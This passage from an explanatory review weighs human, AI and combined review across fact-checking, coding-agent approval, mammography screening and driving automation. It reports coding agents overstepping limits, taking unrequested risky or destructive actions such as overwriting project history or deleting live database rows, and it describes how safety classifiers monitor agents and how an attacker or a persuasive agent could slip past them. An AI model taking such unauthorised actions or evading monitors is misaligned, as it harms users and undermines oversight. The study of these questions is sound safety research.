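*V* also shows whether blurring the AI's advice would help. Reporting both 0.4 and 0.6 as 0.5 raises accuracy only if *V*(0.5) is higher than the average of *V*(0.4) and *V*(0.6). Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters suggested that vaguer advice might be better because it keeps people working. In the experiment that measured *V*, people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when *x* was 0.5. But this loss of effort reduced accuracy only slightly, and the measured curve gave no reason to blur the advice.

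To estimate *V*, the researchers had 1,501 people judge 30 statements each in July 2024. The statements came from Wikipedia, some altered to make them false, and about two thirds were true. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer and were told the right answer every time. The researchers used the results to predict how accurate five arrangements would be, then tested the predictions on 2,000 new people two months later. The last column counts automated statements as taking no human time.

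| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 |
| Advice on every statement | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 |
| Simplified advice, with three possible values | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 |
| Routing without advice | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 |
| Routing with advice | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 |
| AI alone | 73.3% | – | 0 |

The "prediction" for advice on every statement is the accuracy in the first stage, where everyone had advice. In the second stage, people with advice on every statement were about a point less accurate than the AI alone, but more accurate than people alone. Both forms of routing were more accurate than the AI alone or people alone, and took less than half as much human time as advice on every statement.

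Advice added almost nothing once routing was in place, and the difference of 0.2 points could easily be chance. A small difference is to be expected because the AI was unsure about every statement that people received, and its probability therefore gave them little information.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. This isn't quite true. People alone did 1.6 points better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also somewhat easier for people, even when they don't see its score. The predictions for routing were still within 0.2 points of the measurements.

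The errors were split differently between people and AI than in the DeepMind experiment. Under routing with advice, people decided about 45% of the statements and were right on roughly 64% of those, so they made about two thirds of all the errors. The share of errors that no person sees depends heavily on how many cases the AI decides alone.

### Why people didn't follow a better adviser

People who saw a confident and calibrated probability from the AI could have matched its accuracy by copying it. They did worse because they gave too much weight to their own information. Of the statements participants called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised advised people's accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1.

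An earlier study by Agarwal and others found the reverse among professional radiologists, who trusted the AI too little but were not overconfident. The researchers suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. If so, training reviewers to trust the AI would help in some workplaces and do little in others.

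Routing avoids the problem because nobody can overrule the AI where it is confident. The researchers also calculated that a statistical formula combining each person's judgement with the AI's in the best possible way would have been right 75.3% of the time, barely better than routing with advice.

### The same design with a 2026 model

Because *V* describes people rather than the AI, Agarwal and colleagues could estimate the effect of replacing GPT-4o with a newer model. They did this for 5,000 of the statements, using GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, with web search.

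| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Advice on every statement | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Routing with advice | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

The gain from routing over the AI alone shrinks from more than two points to less than half a point. People still receive about one statement in seven, but most of these are near the edge of the range where people do better than the AI, so it hardly matters who decides them. Giving people advice on every statement goes from slightly better than the AI alone to more than three points worse.

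These figures are predictions based on the assumption that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as the 2024 participants responded to GPT-4o's. Some of the labels used as correct answers are also wrong. When the researchers checked 20 of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent mistakes, they attributed 12 to an incorrect or ambiguous label. A gain of less than half a point is too small to trust when the labels are this unreliable.

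People may keep a larger advantage on other tasks. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a benchmark on which an AI assistant outperforms untrained people on most questions, but people clearly outperform it on a small, critical set. A second AI model acts as the router and tries to recognise those questions before anyone answers them, instead of relying on the assistant's confidence.

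### How people react to being handed a case

Researchers often evaluate routing by collecting verdicts from people and an AI separately, then calculating what routing would have achieved. The 89.3% at Google DeepMind was calculated this way. It holds only if people judge a case equally well when they know, or can guess, that an AI has passed it to them.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this arrangement on the task of deciding whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Their AI deferred to people on 1,297 of about 150,000 test images. It would have been right on 57.7% of those, compared with 97.8% of the rest. Sending people only the deferred images would cut their work from about 302 hours a month to three. It would also leave about six in seven of the AI's mistakes unseen,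 because an error rate of 2.2% on about 149,000 images produces far more mistakes than one of 42.3% on 1,297.

The researchers then showed 198 people 80 of the deferred images, chosen so that the AI was right on half. Participants who saw no message from the AI were right 58.4% of the time. When told that the AI had deferred, they were right 61.9% of the time, perhaps because they expected a difficult image and looked harder. Seeing the AI's prediction lowered accuracy. On the images the AI got wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% in the other conditions. Bondi and colleagues doubt that these particular effects would hold on other tasks.

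In a medical experiment, telling clinicians that the AI had deferred to them did harm. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians how they would treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Three diseases commonly cause it, and a patient can have any combination of them. For some patients, the AI gave a score for one or two of the diseases and the message "the model defers to you" for the others.

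| On the diseases where the AI's score was unreliable | Right decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI's score shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferring was better than showing a wrong score. The fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments is less likely to be. When the AI showed no score for a disease, clinicians may have taken this as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though they had all confirmed beforehand that a missing score didn't mean that. The Serengeti experiment had only one question per image, so nobody could compare a missing score with a score beside it. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by only two among those who had, but the experiment was not designed to compare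 these groups.

Routing also changes the mix of cases that people see. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained three routing systems on chest X-rays, about 3% of which showed a collapsed lung. When the systems sent a tenth of all the X-rays to people, that tenth included 38% to 48% of the X-rays showing a collapsed lung. AI predictions tend to be less certain for cases that were rare in the training data, so rare cases are more likely to be sent to a person.

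A lopsided mix of cases can mislead reviewers. Pesenti and colleagues had 226 people sort 150 galaxy images into smooth and not smooth. When half the images were smooth, people recognised 72% of the smooth ones. When nine in ten were smooth, they recognised only 62%. Likewise, they recognised a smaller share of the images that were not smooth when those made up nine in ten. This is the opposite of the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss whatever is rare. Participants seem to have expected a more even split and switched answers too readily after a run of identical ones. They received no feedback and no warning about the mix, either of which might have helped.

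Average accuracy fell by about ten points when the mix was lopsided. In the DeepMind experiment, people beat the AI on the hard sentences by 10.8 points, so a drop of that size would have erased nearly all of routing's gain over the AI alone. Routing would still have been much more accurate than people alone. The best evidence that routing can work despite people's reactions to it is the second stage of the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, where people worked under routing and performed as predicted.

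### Confident mistakes

Both fact-checking experiments used well-calibrated confidence scores. Agarwal and colleagues ensured this by adjusting GPT-4o's raw scores against the right answers for thousands of statements. Many firms don't have such answers, and raw scores can be useless. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) reports an attempt to route text-labelling tasks by confidence. On one task, about empathy, the model had a confidence of at least 0.9 on 78% of the items but was right on only 38.3% of them. On the median task, the model was right on 81.5% of the items where it had that much confidence, short of the researchers' target of 85%.

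The choice of threshold can also make results look better than they are. Jain and colleagues picked 0.62 because it was among the best thresholds for the same 1,918 sentences they used to measure accuracy, so their figure of 89.3% is probably slightly too high. Agarwal and colleagues fixed their thresholds before the second stage and still found that routing with advice beat the AI alone by 1.6 points.

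A bigger difference from most review is that errors were common in these experiments. GPT-4o was wrong on 27% of the statements and Google's fact-checker on 12% of the sentences, and the researchers counted every error equally. When bad cases are rare, a calibrated, very confident monitor can still miss many of them. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 commands are dangerous, and a calibrated monitor is 99.95% sure that each of 90,000 commands is safe. It will be wrong about 45 of them. If it passes all 90,000 and sends the other 10,000 to people, even perfect reviewers will catch only 55 of the dangerous commands.

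An attacker would make this worse by looking for commands that the monitor confidently passes, but nobody in these experiments was trying to fool the AI. Lowering the threshold for escalation would send more of the 45 to a person, but only one in every 2,000 commands that person reviewed would be dangerous, and people are bad at finding things that rare.

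## Tests of people supervising AI agents

Developers who approve an agent's commands are looking for rare problems, usually while trying to get other work done. In 2026 several groups measured how well people do this, and two of the experiments also include results for an automated monitor on the same actions.

### How an automated check replaces the prompt

In Claude Code's manual mode, the developer approves most of the agent's actions, and in auto mode a classifier does. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, terminal sessions now start in auto mode by default.

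The developer and the classifier judge from different information. The developer knows what their instructions meant and can read the agent's account of its actions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. Anthropic also removes the files and web pages the agent has read, because they might contain hostile instructions. As a result, the classifier sometimes can't tell whether the agent looked up a detail, such as which job to cancel, or made it up.

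OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can work without asking, and needs approval to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, describes a mode in which a separate AI agent decides whether to approve those actions. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted people for each of the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. After the refusals, Codex found a safer route four times and asked the user three times.

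Auto-review refused 90.3% of the actions in a synthetic test of overeager behaviour, meaning risky steps that the user had not authorised. OpenAI published no human score for that test. On ordinary work, Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of actions that users had approved. Some of the other 0.9% may not be false alarms, because users who click without reading could have approved those actions by mistake.

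### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic's tester study allows a closer comparison because the classifier judged the same dangerous commands as the testers. Anthropic reports that the testers caught 13.6% of these commands and the classifier caught 89%. It also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table can be calculated from these figures.

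| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the classifier could block a command, the number blocked would rise from 937 to 943. If a tester had to confirm each of the classifier's blocks, the number would fall to 137, slightly fewer than the testers blocked on their own.

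The testers stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed. If the testers and the classifier made errors independently, the two shares would be about equal, and the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier missed. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the 1,053 results were independent, but they may not be if many testers saw the same command. The most likely reason for the gap is that some dangerous commands look more harmless than others to both people and classifiers.

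The overlap between the testers' errors and the classifier's made little difference here, because the testers caught so few commands of any kind. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, the total number of commands caught would have risen only to about 953. If the testers had caught 80% of what the classifier missed, it would have risen to about 1,030. Most of the potential benefit of a second reviewer was lost because the testers were inattentive, and only a little because they tended to miss the same commands as the classifier.

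People and AI may overlap less in what they find hard on other work. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compared human teams with AI agents on the same security puzzles and found that those hard for people were not necessarily hard for agents, and vice versa.

Anthropic ran the tester study on its own product and published it while announcing that auto mode would become the default. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they worked in a test environment with no project of their own to protect, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic published no false alarm rate for them, so it is unknown how many harmless commands they would have blocked to get those six extra catches.

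No tester saw the classifier's verdict, so the totals of 943 and 137 are based on the assumption that seeing it would not affect how often people stop commands. A developer who sees a warning might stop far more than 15% of the flagged commands, and one who knows that the classifier has passed a command might stop fewer than 5% of those it missed.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying close attention to permission prompts after answering many of them. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% to about 5% over a session, which fits this description, while the classifier's stayed flat. But testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue can explain only a small part of their poor result.

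Weak oversight may have more to do with the prompts themselves. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show only the command, on a single line. More detailed displays, such as a comparison of a file before and after a change, mostly appear with other kinds of approval. A short command can also start a script whose contents don't appear in the prompt, which gives even a careful reader little information to judge it by.

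Developers also seem to think an agent's actions need less checking than its code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, a difference that could easily be chance. The answers are self-reported and the sample doesn't represent developers in general, but the results are evidence against the idea that only careless developers approve actions carelessly.

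Developers who knew about the risks were no more careful in approving agents' actions. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not heard of one. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review for six of the seven types of action in the survey. However, developers who read the agent's changes line by line were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secret files without close review.

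About 62% of Claude Code users have at some point skipped all permission checks or turned off prompts for shell commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If so, a system that learns from past approvals could permanently allow actions that a user approved out of fatigue.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31, the approval prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the files. A few reports fall into both groups. These counts can't show whether skipping approval is riskier than relying on unclear prompts, because the reports don't include sessions in which nothing went wrong.

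People sometimes keep watching an agent after turning off approval prompts. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users both allowed automatic approval and interrupted the agent more often. These users seem to have moved from approving each step to supervising the work as a whole. The number of interruptions doesn't show how many harmful actions they stop that way.

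### Harm in real sessions

In ordinary use, developers approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but only 61% of the plans it presents. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That may be true, since a plan describes a whole approach and needs only one decision. But people can also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, and there is much less to disagree with in most single commands.

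People who review an agent's plan carefully may still not check its later work carefully. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

Anthropic reported serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions. The data came from May and June 2026, from accounts that had agreed to share it. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database, and manual sessions had the higher rate at every level of severity.

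Anthropic did not assign users to modes at random, and using a model as the grader creates another problem. If the grader tends to miss the same harmful actions as the classifier, auto mode will look safer than it is. Human graders checking a sample of sessions from each mode could reveal this.

The manual sessions also included commands that users' own rules had exempted from prompts, and auto mode ignores the broadest of those rules. Some of the extra harm in manual sessions may therefore come from commands that nobody reviewed. That would still be a reason to prefer auto mode, but it would be little evidence of how well people judge the prompts they see.

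The classifier's miss rate varied between tests. It missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it on synthetic attacks, it missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. It missed 17% (about nine) of the 52 real overeager actions in Anthropic's March 2026 report.

Those nine or so misses are a better guide to where a person could help. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some proposed changes may not mean for it to overwrite the project's history. The user knows what they meant, so in such cases a person's errors should be more independent of the classifier's than they were in the tester study. Some of the 52 actions are in the test set because an employee refused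 them, so people do catch such actions, but the test set doesn't show how often.

Anthropic's March report says that auto mode is not a substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who actually checks every action. The August announcement still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is compatible with the tester study, which measured typical reviewers rather than careful ones. But it works only if people become careful when the stakes are high, and the survey answers from developers of safety-critical systems give little reason to expect that.

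### When a model screens first

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) came closer to testing people and a classifier together. In the study, 113 people who don't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions across email, travel and shopping. Eleven actions were necessary for the assistant's assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

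One group of 34 people approved or refused all 18 actions. A model first screened the same actions for another group of 44. It allowed eight, all of them necessary, and escalated the other ten, including all seven that overreached. In the table, "the model alone" refers to a hypothetical arrangement in which the model blocks everything it would have escalated. The last column is calculated from the other two.

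| Arrangement | Overreach blocked | Necessary actions completed | All actions handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 59.6% | 94.1% | 80.7% |
| Model alone | 100% | 72.7% | 83.3% |
| Model screens, people decide the rest | 53.9% | 96.9% | 80.2% |

The mixed arrangement blocked less overreach than people alone or the model alone, and it handled the smallest share of all actions correctly. But Yan did not test the difference between the first and third rows, and with groups this small it could easily be due to chance. The firm result is that people undid much of the model's protection by approving 46% of the overreaching actions the model had sent them.

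Some of those approvals may have been sensible. More than 80% of people in both groups let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but few would mind. Excluding that action, people alone blocked 68% of the overreach and the mixed arrangement blocked 60%.

Both groups did far better than Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants had no other work to do, read descriptions in plain language, and finished in only about 11 minutes. Nearly two in five actions were overreach, so the low-prevalence effect was unlikely to appear. Stopping most bad actions under these conditions is weak evidence that people would do so at work.

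A third group of 35 people set their own rules beforehand. For each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something, they chose whether the assistant could always act, had to ask first or could never act. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who reviewed every action, and the difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the assistant asked for permission, people with rules approved 67% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the group without rules.

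In this experiment, a partly automated arrangement clearly did worse than people alone. People had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, so automatic approval doesn't explain most of these failures. Writing the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment can't confirm this because they saw only the actions their own rules sent back to them. Yan added some participants to the partly automated group later without random assignment, though the result was similar without them. All three groups felt about equally in control.

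### Checking an agent's finished work

People also supervise agents by inspecting their output. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent and six short tasks each. Two of the agent's solutions were correct, two failed the automatic checks, and two had a silent defect, a mistake that the checks didn't catch. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

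Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution four or five out of five. Reviewers' stated confidence is therefore a poor measure of whether they have checked properly.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks. They looked into a risk specific to the task in 40 cases and produced evidence that would have revealed the defect in 35, but in five of those 35 they failed to see what the evidence meant. Some failures came from a lack of skill as well as a lack of attention. Programmers who rated themselves as advanced fixed 57% of the silent defects, while beginners fixed 17%.

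A visible failure seemed to make people look harder, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct solution came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. If it holds up, people supervising an agent that rarely fails visibly will get few reminders to check its work. Two thirds of the agent's solutions in this experiment were faulty, so participants got far more reminders than most developers do.

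A better display may save time without making people more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied an agent that uses a web browser to find information and carry out errands. In their first study, 12 people ran three tasks at once, and 16 of the 31 completed attempts produced a wrong result. People often missed small errors in a long record of the agent's steps.

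The researchers then designed an interface that set out what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Another 12 people found errors faster with it (*g* = −0.65 for time), but they were not meaningfully more accurate (*g* = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (*g* = 0.85). These estimates are rough because there were only 12 participants. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that displays summarising the process made this worse.

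These errors were unintentional. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research showing that people rarely notice when someone uses a compromised agent to deceive them.

The two experiments on finished work show that people miss many of an agent's mistakes, but not whether people and the agent together did worse than either would alone. Neither experiment had a group do the tasks without an agent or measured how an automated monitor did on the same errors.

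### Security analysts and too many alerts

Cybersecurity teams have worked with automated monitors for much longer than developers have. Their software monitors a network and raises alerts, and analysts decide which ones matter. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite a 2023 industry report in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them and said that 83% were false. On those figures, about 760 alerts a day are real. If analysts picked alerts at random, they would leave about 510 of the real ones unexamined.

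Analysts learn which types of alert are usually harmless and ignore them. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it fails when a real intrusion sets off a type of alert they ignore. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical work, even though handing the decisions to AI would remove the bottleneck of analysts' limited time.

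Conklin and colleagues object that systems which send the riskiest cases to people usually assume the reviewer's capacity is constant. Their example is a submarine technician who watches a security display covering nearly a thousand devices along with other duties. The technician is busiest in crowded waters or during an emergency, and an intrusion would do the most damage at some of those times. Similarly, research on trusted AI monitors that pass suspicious work to people has mostly assumed the quality of the human reviewers rather than measured it.

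Conklin and colleagues propose estimating how busy the technician is from data the submarine already collects, such as its depth and the number of vessels nearby, and holding back low-value alerts at busy times. Because this could teach the technician to approve whatever still gets through, the design also sends some cases for compulsory review. They have not tested the design, and they only hypothesise that such data can predict when human review gets worse.

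## Outcomes in cancer screening and driving

Most experiments on shared review count wrong answers on test cases. Breast screening programmes measure harm more directly by counting cancers that appear after an all-clear, and road safety agencies do so by counting crashes. Both fields have also changed how they divide work between people and machines, so researchers can compare the old division with the new one.

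### Two readers for every mammogram

In many European programmes, two radiologists independently read each mammogram (breast X-ray). If either sees something suspicious, a consensus meeting or a third reader may decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of Germany's programme.

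Double reading combines the two rules from the formal models. Either of two readers can flag a mammogram, but someone has to confirm the flag before the woman is called back. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* gives figures for 257,671 mammograms from southern Denmark. The first reader alone caught 63.7% of the cancers, and the full procedure caught 73.9%. The false alarm rate was about 2% in both cases.

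### Marks on every scan

Software has marked suspicious spots on mammograms since the late 1990s. In the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, the marks served as a cheap second opinion. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) is a study of 43 facilities, seven of which adopted the software. At those seven, the share of cancers detected rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, an increase that could be due to chance. The false alarm rate rose from 9.8% to 12.8%, and biopsies increased by about a fifth.

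Lehman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, compared more than 600,000 mammograms read with or without software that marks suspicious areas. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the marks and 87.3% without them, with nearly identical false alarm rates. Among radiologists who worked both ways, the catch rate was lower with the marks. Automation bias would explain this if they searched the unmarked areas less carefully. Neither study measured the software alone, so we can't tell whether radiologists using the marks did worse than both the software alone and radiologists alone.

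### Sorting scans by risk

A Swedish trial called MASAI used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each scan. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that one radiologist read the scans the AI rated as low or intermediate risk, and two read the high-risk ones. The AI also advised the radiologists on the scans they read. A radiologist therefore read every scan, whereas routing by confidence can leave some to the AI alone.

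*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to one of two groups. Interval cancers are those that screening missed and that were found before the next round or within two years.

| | AI-supported reading | Two readers, no AI |
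|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |

The gain in catch rate is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.031). ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that AI support cut reading work by 44% in an interim analysis. That is equivalent to about 1.1 readings per scan instead of two. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the same analysis, of the first 80,033 women, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without.

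Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI (roughly 82 women compared with 93). The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so AI support may not have reduced them at all. Gommers and colleagues aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and narrowly did. The title of ecancer's report implies a firmer result than this. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers larger than two centimetres (38 compared with 48), but the researchers report this only as a description.

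The trial also doesn't show how many lives AI support saves, although screening found more cancers with it. The figures in the table imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. That is 1.4 more per 1,000, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared afterwards. Most of the extra cancers would probably have stayed hidden until the next screening round or later, and some might never have caused harm. Finding a cancer a round early can still save a life, and the improvement was in invasive cancers rather than in-situ ones, which more often stay harmless.

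Even so, the trial is strong evidence against the claim that mixed review does worse than both people alone and AI alone. AI-supported reading caught more cancers than people alone, without raising more false alarms. The weaker claim, that mixed review does worse than the better of the two, remains open because no group in the trial had the AI reading alone.

Using AI only to sort scans also limits the harm when it underrates a cancer. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* covers 1,254 cancers that an AI scored from 1 to 10. The AI gave 80% the top score and 26 the lowest. If only top-scoring scans went to two radiologists, the other 252 cancers would get one reader. Based on the Danish figures, the chance of catching an average cancer would fall from 74% to 64%, and the chance would be lower still for a well-hidden one. If the AI could clear those scans without a radiologist,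 all 252 cancers would be missed.

In the German study, the AI instead labelled some scans as normal and raised an alert if a radiologist passed a scan it had rated highly suspicious. Among about 463,000 women, radiologists using the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. The study is weaker evidence than the Swedish trial because the radiologists chose when to use the AI. The researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, but only for those they had measured.

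### When the AI is wrong about a scan

Good average results can coexist with serious automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

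*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes a case that is harder to interpret. Radiologists reread 758 mammograms from a screening programme, half of which showed cancer. Two people read each mammogram and a consensus discussion followed, as in normal screening.

| | Cancers caught | Harmless scans flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 2% |
| Rereading without AI | 81% | 33% |
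| Rereading with AI | 75% | 14% |

With the AI's advice, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had caught without it and caught 16 that they had missed. The net loss of 23 seems to reflect a shift towards the threshold used in normal screening rather than harm from automation. Without the advice, the radiologists had flagged a third of healthy women, probably because cancer was so common in the sample, and no screening programme could sustain that rate. The researchers had calibrated the AI to behave like a radiologist in normal screening.

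With AI, the distance between the signal detection bell curves for healthy and cancerous scans grew from about 1.3 to 1.75. This means the radiologists got better at telling the two kinds of scan apart, even though they caught fewer cancers. The first two rows of the table are also a striking case of the low-prevalence effect, because the mammograms were the same in both.

### How AI does alone

Most evidence on AI reading alone comes from old scans whose outcomes are known. When researchers set the AI in the Norwegian study to the same false alarm rate as the first reader, it caught 68.3% of the cancers and the reader caught 68.6%.

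*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a system on 115,973 cases. The AI found 9.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.5 for the first reader, but it would have recalled 6.5% of women instead of 5.5%. That is about two more cancers and eight more false alarms per 1,000 women. The study accepted a false-alarm rate up to five percentage points above the radiologists', which would allow roughly twice as many false alarms.

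The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD came closer to measuring people, AI and the combination on the same women. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. Scans with an AI risk score above a set threshold went to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged them. Dembrower and colleagues reported in 2023 that, among 55,581 women, the two radiologists found 250 cancers, the AI found 246, and all three together found 269. The AI therefore found 19 cancers that both radiologists missed, and the radiologists found 23 that the AI missed.

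Here the combination found more cancers than either part alone, as one would expect when any reader, human or AI, can flag a case. It also gave the consensus meeting more cases to review. The 246 cancers credited to the AI depended on people too, because radiologists at the meeting decided which women to recall. None of these studies let an AI make that decision by itself.

### Cars that a driver must watch

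In the car industry, "partial automation" means a system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises by watching the road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, looked for safety benefits in crash and insurance records and found little evidence of any beyond those of simpler features, such as automatic emergency braking (IIHS, 2024).

The clearest figures come from the Nissan Rogue, in police records of cars running into the vehicle ahead.

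| Equipment | Change in front-to-rear crashes, compared with no such features |
|---|---|
| Collision warning and emergency braking | −49% |
| The same, plus cruise control that keeps its distance | −54% |
| Partial automation, which also centres the car in its lane | −62% |

Cars with partial automation had the best result, but the extra reduction in crashes probably came from their headlights or their drivers. When the institute's Jessica Cicchino split the crashes by road type, she found the same apparent benefit on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to switch the system on, as on fast ones. The cars with partial automation were also more likely to have good headlights, and the differences in crash rates were greatest in the dark. Insurance claims for Rogues showed no added benefit from partial automation, and neither claims nor crash records for BMWs showed a significant one.

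These records also don't show clear harm. They don't indicate whether the system was on at the time of a crash, and most drivers use it only occasionally. If drivers used it for a tenth of their miles and it raised their crash rate by half on those miles, their total crashes would rise by only 5%, which would be easy to miss. The "unsafe valley" could therefore exist on the road without appearing in these figures. The cars were also five to 11 years old, and newer systems may be better or worse.

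### The Tempe crash

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

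| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a show |
| 5.6 | The car detects the pedestrian but never correctly classifies her |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver would now have her in view |
| About 2 | Last moment at which full braking would stop the car in time |
| 1.2 | The car determines that a collision is imminent and holds back its brakes for a second |
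| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer left |

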